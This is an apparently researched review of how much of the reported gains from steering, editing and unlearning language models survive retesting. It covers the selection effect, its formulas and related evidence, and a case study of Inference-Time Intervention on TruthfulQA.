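# How Much of a Safety Intervention's Reported Gain Survives Retesting: Steering, Editing and Unlearning of Language Models

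## What safety interventions are and how their settings are chosen

A safety intervention is a change to a trained language model meant to make it behave more safely or truthfully. Most take far less computation than retraining the model. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity while it produces text. Editing overwrites a small part of the model's weights. Unlearning trains the model further so that it loses chosen material, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons.

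All of these methods have adjustable settings. Researchers commonly try many combinations, keep the one that scores best on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and report that score as the method's result. Because the settings were chosen using the same questions, the score tends to overstate how well the method will do on new ones. Later teams have retested a number of published interventions under other conditions, which helps show how much of each gain survives.

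### Activations and layers

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. In between, the text passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in many models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each layer every token has its own long list of numbers, called its activation vector or hidden state. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the arithmetic of one layer as a sum:

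h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the token's vector after layer l. The term a(l) comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m(l) comes from a feed-forward block, a small two-step network that works on each token separately. Every layer adds to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream.

Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes anew for each text. Editing and unlearning change its weights, which are set during training and stay the same from one text to the next.

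### Steering

Steering depends on a hypothesis about activations: that a concept such as honesty or toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of activation vectors. To find the direction, a researcher runs the model on examples of the wanted behaviour and on examples of its opposite, averages the activations at one layer over each group, and subtracts:

v = (mean activation on wanted examples) − (mean activation on opposite examples)

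While the model generates text, the researcher adds a multiple of this steering vector to its activations:

h' = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A larger α pushes harder, and a negative one pushes the other way.

In a toy case from *Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025), a model has wrongly chosen London as the capital of France. The wanted example is the question followed by "Paris", and the opposite example is the same question followed by "London". Averaging the difference in activations between the two examples over many such mistakes gives a vector that points away from the model's own errors. For a model of 7 billion parameters, the vector takes up less than 10 kilobytes, and an operator can switch it off at any time.

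Cui and Chen steer models away from social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and towards truthful answers. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) lists work on suppressing hallucinations and on giving safe responses without blanket refusal, and warns that disturbing a model's activations can also damage its fluency or reasoning. The AI developer Anthropic describes a related technique, activation capping, which keeps a model's activations within limits along one direction so that the model does not drift out of its assistant role. According to *The Assistant Axis*, the paper behind that work, such drift can lead to harmful or bizarre behaviour.

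### Editing

Knowledge editing changes what a model outputs about a particular fact. The dominant approach, locate-then-edit, first looks for the place where the model stores the fact and then rewrites the weights there.

Meng and colleagues locate facts by causal tracing. They run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all the activations. They run it again with noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle", which usually makes the model answer wrongly. In a third run they keep the noise but restore a single activation to its clean value, and measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Further tests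 suggested that the facts are located in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers.

Their editing method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix W of such a block as a lookup table, in which a vector called a key retrieves another called a value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes the key k that the block produces at the end of the subject's name. It then searches for a value u that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for disturbing what the model predicts about the Space Needle in general. Finally it changes W so that k retrieves u. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, give the simplest form of this last step:

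W' = W + (u − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying both sides by k gives W'k = Wk + (u − Wk) = u, so the edited block returns exactly the new value. ROME itself adds a correction, estimated from Wikipedia text, so that the edit disturbs other stored facts less.

Of the three families, editing is the least connected to safety, since most tests of it use harmless facts, such as where a building stands. It is included here because it is a way to correct false or outdated statements without retraining the model, which Suresh and Hariharan describe as prohibitively expensive for a single fact. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also lists editing among the current approaches to removing hazardous knowledge.

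### Unlearning

Ordinary training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the training text. Unlearning raises the loss on a forget set, the material that the model should lose. Done alone, this gradient ascent is, as Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, report, notoriously unstable and often damages unrelated abilities. Researchers therefore add a retain set of material that the model should keep, and hold the loss down there. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, give the basic objective, known as GradDiff, which amounts to:

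minimise −(loss on forget set) + λ × (loss on retain set)

The weight λ sets how much the researcher cares about retention relative to forgetting.

WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security (*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, 2026). *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses papers and documents from these fields, supplied by WMDP, as the forget set and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. Unlearning succeeds if the model has low accuracy on the WMDP questions and high accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

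The two aims conflict. When Yang and colleagues applied GradDiff to a 7-billion-parameter model, its combined accuracy on the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions fell from 52.8% to 27.0%, close to chance for four-option questions. Its MMLU accuracy also fell, from 58.5% to 44.4%.

The main argument for unlearning as a safety measure is that a model without knowledge of how to make a weapon cannot provide instructions, even to a user who gets past its refusals. Barez and colleagues doubt that unlearning is enough on its own. A model may rebuild a removed capability from harmless knowledge that it kept, and several teams have restored unlearned material with a small amount of further training.

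### How many choices a researcher makes

The formulas above don't specify the layer, the strength α, the weight λ or when to stop training. A setting is one choice of value for every adjustable part, and tuning means trying many settings and keeping the one that scores best.

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, count 14 hyperparameters, or settings that a researcher chooses by hand, in a single steering pipeline. (Their table has 15 rows, one of which is the choice of model.) Some of these settings determine how many pairs of examples to use and how to match them. Others concern the vector, such as the formula that extracts it and the token at which to read the activations. The rest govern the intervention itself, including which layers and tokens receive the vector, how strongly it is applied, and how randomly the model samples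 its words. The researchers fixed most of these settings and varied only a few, but their full sweep still produced 320 sets of generated text.

The choice of settings matters a good deal. Deshpande and colleagues used steering to produce examples of bad behaviour for training automatic detectors, and only 41 of their 136 steering configurations yielded a better detector than plain prompting did. Cui and Chen searched 18 layers and strengths from 0.25 to 32, well over 100 settings for each task and model. On sycophancy and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the search sometimes selected very high strengths, and the selected settings lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 21 and 13 points, respectively. A search that ranks settings only by target score does not penalize such damage. Restricting the strength to 5 or less reduced the average loss to 9%.

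Editing involves fewer choices, but the choice of layer is important. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes that researchers commonly choose the layer by causal tracing and that an edit may succeed at any of several layers.

Unlearning is probably the most sensitive to its settings. Yang and colleagues found that the training loss moved steadily in one direction while performance on the test measures first improved and then got worse, so a researcher cannot tell from the loss when to stop. They needed up to seven rounds of tuning to find a good setting, and the best one did not carry over to other models or datasets. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* reports a new search for λ for each model size and forget set. Because training gives so little guidance, researchers use the evaluation measures themselves to choose settings. On one benchmark, Yang and colleagues chose among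 their runs by Extraction Strength, which measures how readily a model reproduces memorised text and is also part of the overall score they report.

### Training, validation and test data

The standard protection is to divide the data into training, validation and test sets. The researcher uses the training data to build the intervention, for instance to compute the steering vector, and the validation data to compare settings. The researcher then uses the test data once, at the end, to score the chosen setting. Held-out data are data that played no part in building the intervention or choosing its setting. Cui and Chen follow this scheme, splitting their data into training, validation and test sets in a 3:1:1 ratio.

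Suppose that a model answers 50% of questions truthfully, and that steering raises the true rate to exactly 58% at each of three strengths. A researcher tests each strength on 100 validation questions and 100 test questions. Because these samples are small, the measured scores vary around 58%.

| Steering strength | Correct on validation (of 100) | Correct on test (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
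| 1 | 56 | 55 |
| 2 | 60 | 57 |
| 4 | 57 | 61 |

A researcher who tunes on the test questions picks strength 4 and reports 61, a gain of 11 points. One who tunes on the validation questions picks strength 2, scores it on the test questions and reports 57, a gain of 7. The true gain is 8. The second researcher is also slightly off, but that error could as easily have gone the other way. Taking the highest of several test scores pushes the error upwards on average, by an amount that depends on the number of settings and questions. This overstatement is the selection effect. (The 60 in the validation column suffers from it as well, which is why nobody should report that figure as the result.)

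Choosing a steering strength on test data instead of validation data can raise the reported score only slightly or not at all. In the sycophancy experiments of Deshpande and colleagues, one version of steering did best on validation data at strength 0.8, where its test score was 0.771. The best test score was 0.781, at strength 0.6. This score measures how well the resulting detector separates sycophantic answers from others, and guessing would score 0.5. For hallucination, the same version did best at strength 0.9 on both sets, so either method would have given the same score.

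### Four ways to retest a gain

Choosing the setting again on held-out data is the cleanest check for a selection effect, because the model, benchmark and scoring stay the same. However, validation and test questions usually come from the same source, so they share any flaw that steering can exploit, such as a pattern in the wrong answers, and the check won't detect a gain that comes from that flaw. With a small validation set, the chosen setting can also be truly worse, and then part of the drop in the gain comes from the poorer choice rather than an earlier overstatement.

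A cross-dataset test keeps the same setting but uses questions collected in a different way. It can reveal that a gain depended on the format or subject matter of the original benchmark. If the gain shrinks, the test cannot separate the effect of selecting the setting from the effect of real differences between the datasets, because both lower the new score.

Sometimes the problem is how success is defined. A common measure of editing, which Suresh and Hariharan also use, counts an edit as successful whenever the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. An edited model can pass even if a third answer is more probable than either. Corrected scoring replaces such a rule with one closer to the behaviour that matters. It provides little evidence about selection, because the setting is still the one that scored best under the old rule.

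Replication, in which another team repeats an experiment on the same models or on new ones, can catch coding errors, undocumented choices and results peculiar to one model. How much it shows depends on what the new team changes. Suresh and Hariharan began by running the original code with the original settings, which is the right way to confirm that published numbers are reproducible. But if those settings were chosen because they happened to score well on that benchmark, a repeat on the same questions would give the same inflated score. If a method fails on a new model, it may not work there, or it may only need retuning, as the results of Yang and colleagues suggest for unlearning.

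### Surviving share

The surviving share is the gain that a retest finds, divided by the gain first reported. If the researcher in the invented example had published the 11-point gain and a retest had then chosen the strength on validation data, the calculation would be:

Reported gain: 61 − 50 = 11 points. Gain on retest: 57 − 50 = 7 points.
Surviving share: 7 / 11 = 0.64

Sampling noise in both measurements affects the ratio. A retest that measured exactly the true rate of 58 would have given 0.73. When the first gain is only a point or two, a handful of questions can move the ratio from negative to well above 1.

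The ratio also has meaning only when the model and the metric are the same on both sides. If an edit raises the old, lenient score by 90 points and a strict one by 40, the ratio 40/90 does not mean that 44% of the effect survived, because the two scores measure different things. Models also differ in how much they can improve. One that already answers 90% of questions correctly can gain at most 10 points, however well the intervention works. When a retest changes the model or the scoring, it is sounder to report each result with its own baseline and omit the ratio.

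## How far picking the best score overstates it

The selection effect, also called the winner's curse, arises because the highest of several scores is usually a lucky one. Its size depends mainly on how many settings the researcher tried, how many questions each was tested on, and how similarly the settings behave.

### Deriving the selection effect

Suppose K settings all have the same true accuracy p, and a researcher scores each on the same N questions. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the score on one question has a standard deviation of σ = √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 50%. The average over N questions has a standard deviation of σ/√N. With 200 questions that is 0.035, so a setting with a true accuracy of 50% will typically score 3 or 4 percentage points too high or too low.

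Let c_K be the average value of the largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. If the K scores were independent, the best would exceed the true accuracy by about c_K × σ/√N on average.

Scores from one intervention are not independent, since much the same model is answering the same questions. Each setting's luck therefore has a part that it shares with the others and a part of its own. If ρ is the correlation between two settings' results on the same question, the shared part has variance ρσ²/N and the individual part has variance (1 − ρ)σ²/N. Shared luck moves every score up or down together. It has no influence on which setting wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the individual part inflates the winner's score:

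overstatement ≈ c_K × σ × √(1 − ρ) / √N

For 20 settings, 200 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, this gives:

Independent scores: 1.87 × 0.5 / √200 = 0.066, or 6.6 points.
Correlation of 0.8: 6.6 × √0.2 = 3.0 points.

If the unmodified model also has a true accuracy of 50%, a researcher could expect to report a gain of 3 to 7 points for an intervention that does nothing.

The correlation ρ is easy to estimate from a log of answers. If two settings have the same accuracy p, exactly one of them is right on a fraction 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the questions. At 50% accuracy, a correlation of 0.8 means that this happens on one question in ten. If it happens on one in five, ρ is 0.6 and the overstatement in the example rises to 4.2 points. Strong steering changes more answers than weak steering, so a sweep over very different strengths probably has a lower correlation than a sweep over similar ones.

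### When the effect shrinks

Using more questions reduces the overstatement, but halving it takes four times as many. The number of settings matters less than one might expect. The table gives the average overstatement in points for settings that all have a true accuracy of 50% and whose scores have a correlation of 0.8. If the scores were independent, the figures would be about 2.2 times as large.

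| Questions | 5 settings | 20 settings | 100 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| 200 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 800 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3,200 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The effect almost disappears when one setting is clearly the best, because that setting wins with or without luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) considers two models tested on 500 tasks. When the true success rates are 50% and 50.5%, the worse model comes out ahead 43% of the time, and the winner's score is 1.25 points too high on average. The formula for two tied, independent settings gives 1.26. When the rates are 50% and 60%, the bias is less than 0.01 points.

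Retesting the best-scoring setting on new questions removes the bias, provided the questions come from the same source and the researcher doesn't use them to choose again. The good luck that helped the setting win doesn't carry over to new questions, so its expected score on them is its true accuracy, however many settings were searched. A single retest is still noisy. With 200 new questions the standard error is 3.5 points, more than the 3-point bias in the correlated example, so one retest could easily miss that bias. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, average over many random splits of the questions in a reporting procedure called SIREN.

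### Leaderboards

Public leaderboards also pick the best score, but among models rather than settings. Xu and colleagues estimate the resulting overstatement with a bootstrap, which treats the observed tasks as a stand-in for all the tasks the benchmark could have contained. They draw a smaller random sample of m tasks from the benchmark's N, with replacement, rank the models on it, and measure how much the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They average this excess over 5,000 samples, multiply it by √(m/N) to scale it to the full benchmark, and subtract the result from the top score.

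The bootstrap samples need to be smaller than the benchmark because equally good models will score slightly differently by chance. In a full-size sample, these chance gaps are about as large as the sampling noise, and the bootstrap would partly treat them as real differences. Smaller samples are noisier, so the gaps matter less. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, each sample has m = 268 tasks.

Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven. The smallest correction was on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, and the largest was on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two systems tied for first place at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. The top score there rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the correction.

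SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries. For that many tied, independent entries, the simple formula would give an overstatement of nearly 5 points, but the bootstrap estimate is 0.9. Most of the entries are too far behind the leaders to have a real chance of winning, and different systems probably tend to solve the same tasks. The number of settings in a search can therefore be a poor guide to the size of the selection effect, which depends on how many settings are close to the top and how differently they behave.

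To check the correction, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks into two halves 200 times, ranking the models on one half and rescoring them on the other. The first-place score was off by an average of 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 points with it. The 2.38 figure overstates the problem for the full leaderboards, because a benchmark of half the size has about 1.4 times the bias. In a simulation with known true scores, the correction reduced the winner's average bias from 1.41 to 0.21 points.

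The bootstrap corrects only for luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. It can't detect whether a developer tuned a system against the benchmark before submitting it, or whether a model saw the tasks in training. It can also overcorrect. In the two-model case with a 10-point gap, it subtracts 0.18 points, although the true bias is below 0.01.

### A formula for settings that truly differ

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better than the current version. Their formula drops the assumption that all candidates are equally good. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, and e the standard deviation of each candidate's individual luck. Of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate, only the fraction s²/(s²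 + e²) is real on average. The rest is overstatement, which in the notation used here comes to:

overstatement = c_K × e² / √(s² + e²) + (average shared error)

The shared error comes from testing every candidate on the same questions and comparing it with the same current version, and it averages zero on fresh questions. If the candidates don't truly differ, s is 0 and the formula reduces to the earlier result, c_K × e, with e = σ√(1 − ρ)/√N. In the example with 20 settings and a correlation of 0.8, e is 1.6 points. If the settings' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the overstatement falls from 3.0 points to 0.9.

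A researcher who tries only one candidate can also overstate its gain, by reporting it only when it appears to help. Suppose that a rewrite truly lowers accuracy by e, and that the random error in its measured effect has a standard deviation of e. Hu and Tang calculate that when the rewrite appears to help, its measured effect is too high by 1.53e on average. Publishing only the interventions that beat the unmodified model would overstate their gains in a similar way.

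In their pre-registered experiments, small Qwen models proposed four rewrites per round and reused the same questions throughout. With 16 questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points, depending on the model and task. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The formula assumes fresh questions, so strictly it applies only to a rewrite accepted in a loop's first round. For those rewrites, a version that allows for the acceptance rule predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 questions, and the observed average was 9.1. Predictions for individual tasks were less accurate, sometimes off by 4 to 6 points.

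Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, with 16 validation questions. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, the validation score rose by 38.8 points and held-out accuracy by 19.2, a surviving share of 0.49. On Banking77, which involves sorting bank customers' queries, the figures were 18.8 and 1.2, a share of 0.06. With 256 validation questions, the two measurements differed by at most 3 points in runs of the same length, and by 3.7 points on Banking77 in longer runs. (GEPA's developers published results from separate test sets, so their claims don't have this problem.)

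### Evidence that reusing a test does little harm

Two large studies from 2019 looked for damage from heavy reuse of test data and found very little.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) analysed 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit predictions for a hidden test set. Kaggle divides each test set in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition and can tune against them, while scores on the private part decide the winner at the end. A public score well above the private one suggests that a contestant has overfitted to the public part.

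The two scores almost always agreed closely, even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions. In the largest competitions, they differed by about 1 point at most for the top 10% of submissions, which had the most opportunity to benefit from selection. Of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, five had clearly larger average gaps. Three of these had small test sets, one had data from only seven people, and in the fifth the organisers had not divided the data randomly. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic and warns that contestants can easily overfit the public score. However, many of the competitions it plots were chosen because they had the largest gaps, so they are little evidence of how common the problem is.

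These results fit the formula well. With 10,000 examples, σ/√N is half a point, so the best score among 35,000 equally good submissions would exceed their true accuracy by only about 2 points if the scores were independent, and by less than 1 point if their correlation were 0.8. The Kaggle data also provide evidence about adaptive search. The formula assumes that the researcher fixes the list of settings in advance, whereas contestants look at each score before deciding what to try next. In theory this can produce a much larger bias, though it seldom did in these competitions.

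Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used for almost ten years. They followed the original collection and labelling procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

The pattern across models suggests that something other than selection caused this large drop. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, since their developers had the longest history of test results to learn from. Instead, they lost slightly less than older models. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, and the best model in the study fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so the gap between them grew from 26.4 to 28.2 points. The order of the models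 hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the newly collected images, and they conclude that accuracy fell because the new test sets were slightly harder.

The ImageNet result suggests that a cross-dataset test is a poor measure of selection. Scores fell by more than 10 points on a careful attempt to reproduce the original dataset, with little or no sign of a selection effect. A dataset collected for a different purpose could differ from the original much more.

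### Two fields where progress disappeared

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a user can search for pictures like a given one. For years, researchers had reported steep progress, often more than doubling the accuracy of a method from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found that most papers had no validation set. Researchers had measured test accuracy at intervals during training and reported the highest value.

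Musgrave's team compared 14 methods, giving each the same network and 50 rounds of automatic tuning on data separate from the test set, then averaging ten training runs. The differences between old and new methods nearly disappeared. On a dataset of bird photographs, the 2006 method found a correct match first 68.1% of the time, more often than any of its successors. On the other two datasets, the best newer methods led by 3 to 4 points.

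Selection on the test set was only one cause. Some papers started from a stronger network than the methods they compared against, which could add 10 points on the bird photographs before any training. Others copied old baseline figures from a poor implementation. Musgrave and colleagues corrected all these faults together, so we can't tell from their results how much each one contributed. Given the size of the claimed improvements, weak baselines probably mattered more than selection on the test set.

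Domain generalisation has a similar history. Researchers in this field train an image classifier on several kinds of data, such as photographs and paintings, so that it also works on a kind it has never seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared eight specialised methods with ordinary training, which just minimises the average error. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain on seven datasets and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. When they chose settings on validation data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% and the best specialised method 67.2%. Under two other rules for choosing settings, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point either.

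Choosing settings on data from the test domain raised average accuracy by about 2 points. On one artificial dataset of coloured digits, a method called invariant risk minimisation beat ordinary training only when settings were chosen this way, scoring 70.2% against 58.5%. With settings chosen on the training domains, it scored 51.8%, just below the 52.0% of ordinary training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings on one part of the test domain's data and measured accuracy on another, so a winner's curse, or luck with particular images, can't explain this 12-point advantage. The method did work better with those settings, but finding them took labelled examples from the new domain, which by assumption a user would not have. A safety intervention could have the same weakness if its developer chose the steering strength with examples of exactly the behaviour that the test measures.

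The Kaggle and ImageNet studies compared many systems that had all been extensively tuned on the same test. If two methods each get the same number of attempts, their scores are inflated by similar amounts, and the difference between them stays roughly right. But a safety intervention usually gets dozens of attempts while the unmodified model gets one, so the reported gain includes the full overstatement.

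### How large a loss selection can explain

Picking the best of 20 to 100 settings on a few hundred questions should typically lead to a loss of about 2 to 4 points on retesting, if the settings are close in quality and give similar answers. If their answers were fully independent, the loss would be about 9 points for 100 settings on 200 questions, but settings of a single intervention are unlikely to differ that much. With several thousand questions, the expected loss is around a point or less. These are averages, which can be compared with the losses that researchers measured directly by choosing steering strength on separate questions.

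A loss of 3 points would cut a reported gain of 5 points to 2, a surviving share of 0.4, but it would leave 27 points of a 30-point gain, a share of 0.9. So if a 30-point gain on several hundred questions falls by half on retest, selection can explain only a small part of the fall. Most of it must have another cause, such as harder questions, a different scoring rule, a baseline that was too weak, or an error in the original experiment.

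Searches that use very few questions are the main exception. With 16 questions, as in the self-improvement loops, picking the best score can show a gain of well over 10 points even when there is no real improvement.

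## Inference-Time Intervention: truthfulness gains on TruthfulQA and on other datasets

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) is a steering method meant to make a model's answers more truthful. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) reported that it raised the TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, from 32.5% to 65.1%. When they tried the method on three other datasets without changing its settings, accuracy rose by 1.5 to 4.7 points. These two results are not directly comparable because they come from different models and different ways of scoring. A like-for-like comparison does not show that most of the gain disappears away from the benchmark used for tuning.

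### What TruthfulQA measures

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

Each question comes with several true and false reference answers, and there are two ways to score a model. In the generation test, the model writes its own answer, and two fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 judge whether it is true and whether it is informative. Lin and colleagues found that their truth judge was 90 to 96% accurate on answers from models left out of its training data. The main score, true×informative, is the truth score multiplied by the informativeness score.

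The multiple-choice test uses the probability the model assigns to each listed answer instead of having the model write one. A question counts as correct if the true answer has the highest probability.

### How ITI works

The attention part of each layer consists of parallel units called heads, each of which outputs a short vector. LLaMA-7B, the model Li and colleagues studied most closely, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all, and ITI changes the outputs of a few dozen of them.

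To choose them, Li and colleagues join each question to its reference answers, which gives 5,918 question-and-answer pairs with a true or false label. They run the pairs through the model and record every head's output x at the last token. For each head they then train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from x alone whether the answer is true:

p(true) = sigmoid(θ · x)

The vector θ holds the probe's learned weights, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Probes on many heads do no better than chance. The best probe, on a head in layer 14, is 83.3% accurate on pairs outside its training data. ITI keeps the K heads with the most accurate probes.

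For each of these heads, the researchers take the usual difference of averages, true answers minus false ones, and scale it to length 1. This is the head's truthful direction, d. They also measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along d. While the model writes, ITI shifts the head's output at every new token:

x' = x + ασd

The steering strength α is therefore measured in standard deviations. Even a shift of 20 standard deviations in random directions barely changed LLaMA-7B's true×informative score, which went from 30.5% to 31.2%. The same shift along the truthful directions raised it to 42.3%, so the gain depends on the direction of the shift.

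### Tuning on 81 questions

Li and colleagues tuned K and α on LLaMA-7B with 10% of TruthfulQA, or 81 questions. They built the directions from half of these and compared settings on the other half. As the strength α increased, the true×informative score rose and then fell. They chose K = 48 and α = 15 "by considering multiple scores", which isn't a rule another team could apply.

They then used two-fold cross-validation for most of their results. They split the questions into halves, chose the heads and directions on one half, scored the model on the other, and swapped the two. Every question was scored once, with directions from other questions.

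The paper's appendix on model selection explains how this keeps test questions out of the choice of heads and directions, but it doesn't mention removing the 81 tuning questions before the final scoring. The example command in the method's public code (likenneth, in *honest_llama*) doesn't mention removing them either. It sets two folds, 48 heads and a strength of 15. The final scores therefore probably include the questions used in choosing the setting.

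This overlap can't have raised the overall score much, because only about 41 questions were used to compare settings. By the formula for the selection effect, the best of 100 equally good, independent settings would score about 20 points too high on those questions. But they make up only 5% of the benchmark, so the overall score would be only 1 point too high, or less than half a point if the settings' results had a correlation of 0.8.

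### The gains on TruthfulQA

The table gives the main results as percentages. The informativeness column is the true×informative score divided by the true score. Vicuna, like Alpaca, is LLaMA-7B trained further to follow instructions.

| Model and method | True×informative | True | Informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 31.6 | 97 | 25.7 |
| with ITI, built from 5% of questions | 43.5 | 49.1 | 89 | 25.9 |
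| with ITI, two-fold, α = 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 94 | 28.8 |
| with few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 100 | 32.5 |
| with few-shot prompting and ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | 96 | 32.5 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 | 99 | 27.8 |
| with ITI, two-fold | 65.1 | 66.6 | 98 | 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 | 93 | 33.3 |
| with ITI, two-fold | 74.0 | 88.6 | 84 | 38.9 |

Few-shot prompting, which puts sample questions and good answers before the real question, beat ITI by 6 points on LLaMA-7B when both used the same 5% of TruthfulQA. Adding ITI to few-shot prompting gained a further 1.9 points. That gain could easily be noise, because these figures average only three runs, and in a similar experiment ITI's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 5 points.

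The automated judges don't seem to have created the gain. Li and colleagues also rated LLaMA-7B's answers themselves, without knowing which came from the steered model. They found that the judges slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, but saw no sign of bias toward either the steered or the original model.

### How declining to answer raises the score

On TruthfulQA, the answer "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative because it contains no false claim. A model that always gave this answer would therefore get a perfect truth score. The standard prompt instructs the model to give it unless it is completely certain.

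Multiplying the truthfulness rate by the informativeness rate gives a score of zero to a model that declines every question, but a model can still raise its score by declining some. Suppose a model answers 100 questions informatively and gets 40 right. Its score is 40% × 100% = 40%. If it instead declines 30 of the questions it got wrong, 70% of its replies count as true and 70% as informative. Its score rises to 49%, although it gives no more correct answers.

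Li and colleagues found a trade-off of this kind and tracked the number of "no comment" replies as they varied the intervention's strength. When asked which dessert all humans agree is the healthiest and most delicious, LLaMA-7B originally answered chocolate. With ITI it replied that it had no comment, which counts as a change from false to true. Other changes are real improvements, such as when the model's answer about smashing a mirror changed from seven years of bad luck to "the pieces will break".

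The published percentages show that abstention can explain only part of ITI's gains. With ITI, 66.6% of Alpaca's answers were true and about 2% were uninformative, so at least 64% were both true and informative, even if every uninformative answer was a refusal counted as true. Without ITI, that share can't have exceeded 32.7%, the percentage of true answers. The share of answers judged both true and informative therefore rose by at least 31 points, compared with the reported gain of 32.6. The same calculation gives a minimum of 16 points of Vicuna's 22.5-point gain, but only 6 of LLaMA-7B's 13 points in the version built from 5% of the questions.

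The truthful direction itself could also cause refusals, because some of the reference answers that count as true are versions of "I don't know". *A mini-project for the Neel Nanda MATS track* describes an experiment that used the original code and varied the weight of these answers in the direction. Leaving them out didn't significantly change the share of answers that were true and informative, or the share that were false and informative. Giving them ten times the normal weight lowered the false and informative share by 2.7 points, but didn't significantly change the true and informative share.

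### Transfer with the settings unchanged

Li and colleagues applied the directions and settings from TruthfulQA to three datasets collected for other purposes. Natural Questions contains real Google queries, and TriviaQA contains questions written by trivia enthusiasts. GPT-4 wrote a plausible false answer for each question in both, and LLaMA-7B was counted as correct if it gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one. MMLU is already multiple-choice.

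| Dataset | LLaMA-7B | With ITI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6 | 51.3 | 4.7 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6 | 91.1 | 1.5 |
| MMLU | 35.7 | 40.2 | 4.5 |

These gains are much smaller than Alpaca's 32.6 points, but Alpaca's gain is on written answers, while the transfer tests used LLaMA-7B and multiple choice. On TruthfulQA's own multiple-choice test, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 25.7% to 28.8%, a gain of 3.1 points. Two of the three transfer gains are larger than that. The third, on TriviaQA, is smaller, but LLaMA-7B already got nearly 90% of those questions right. ITI removed about 14% of its errors there, compared with 4% on TruthfulQA.

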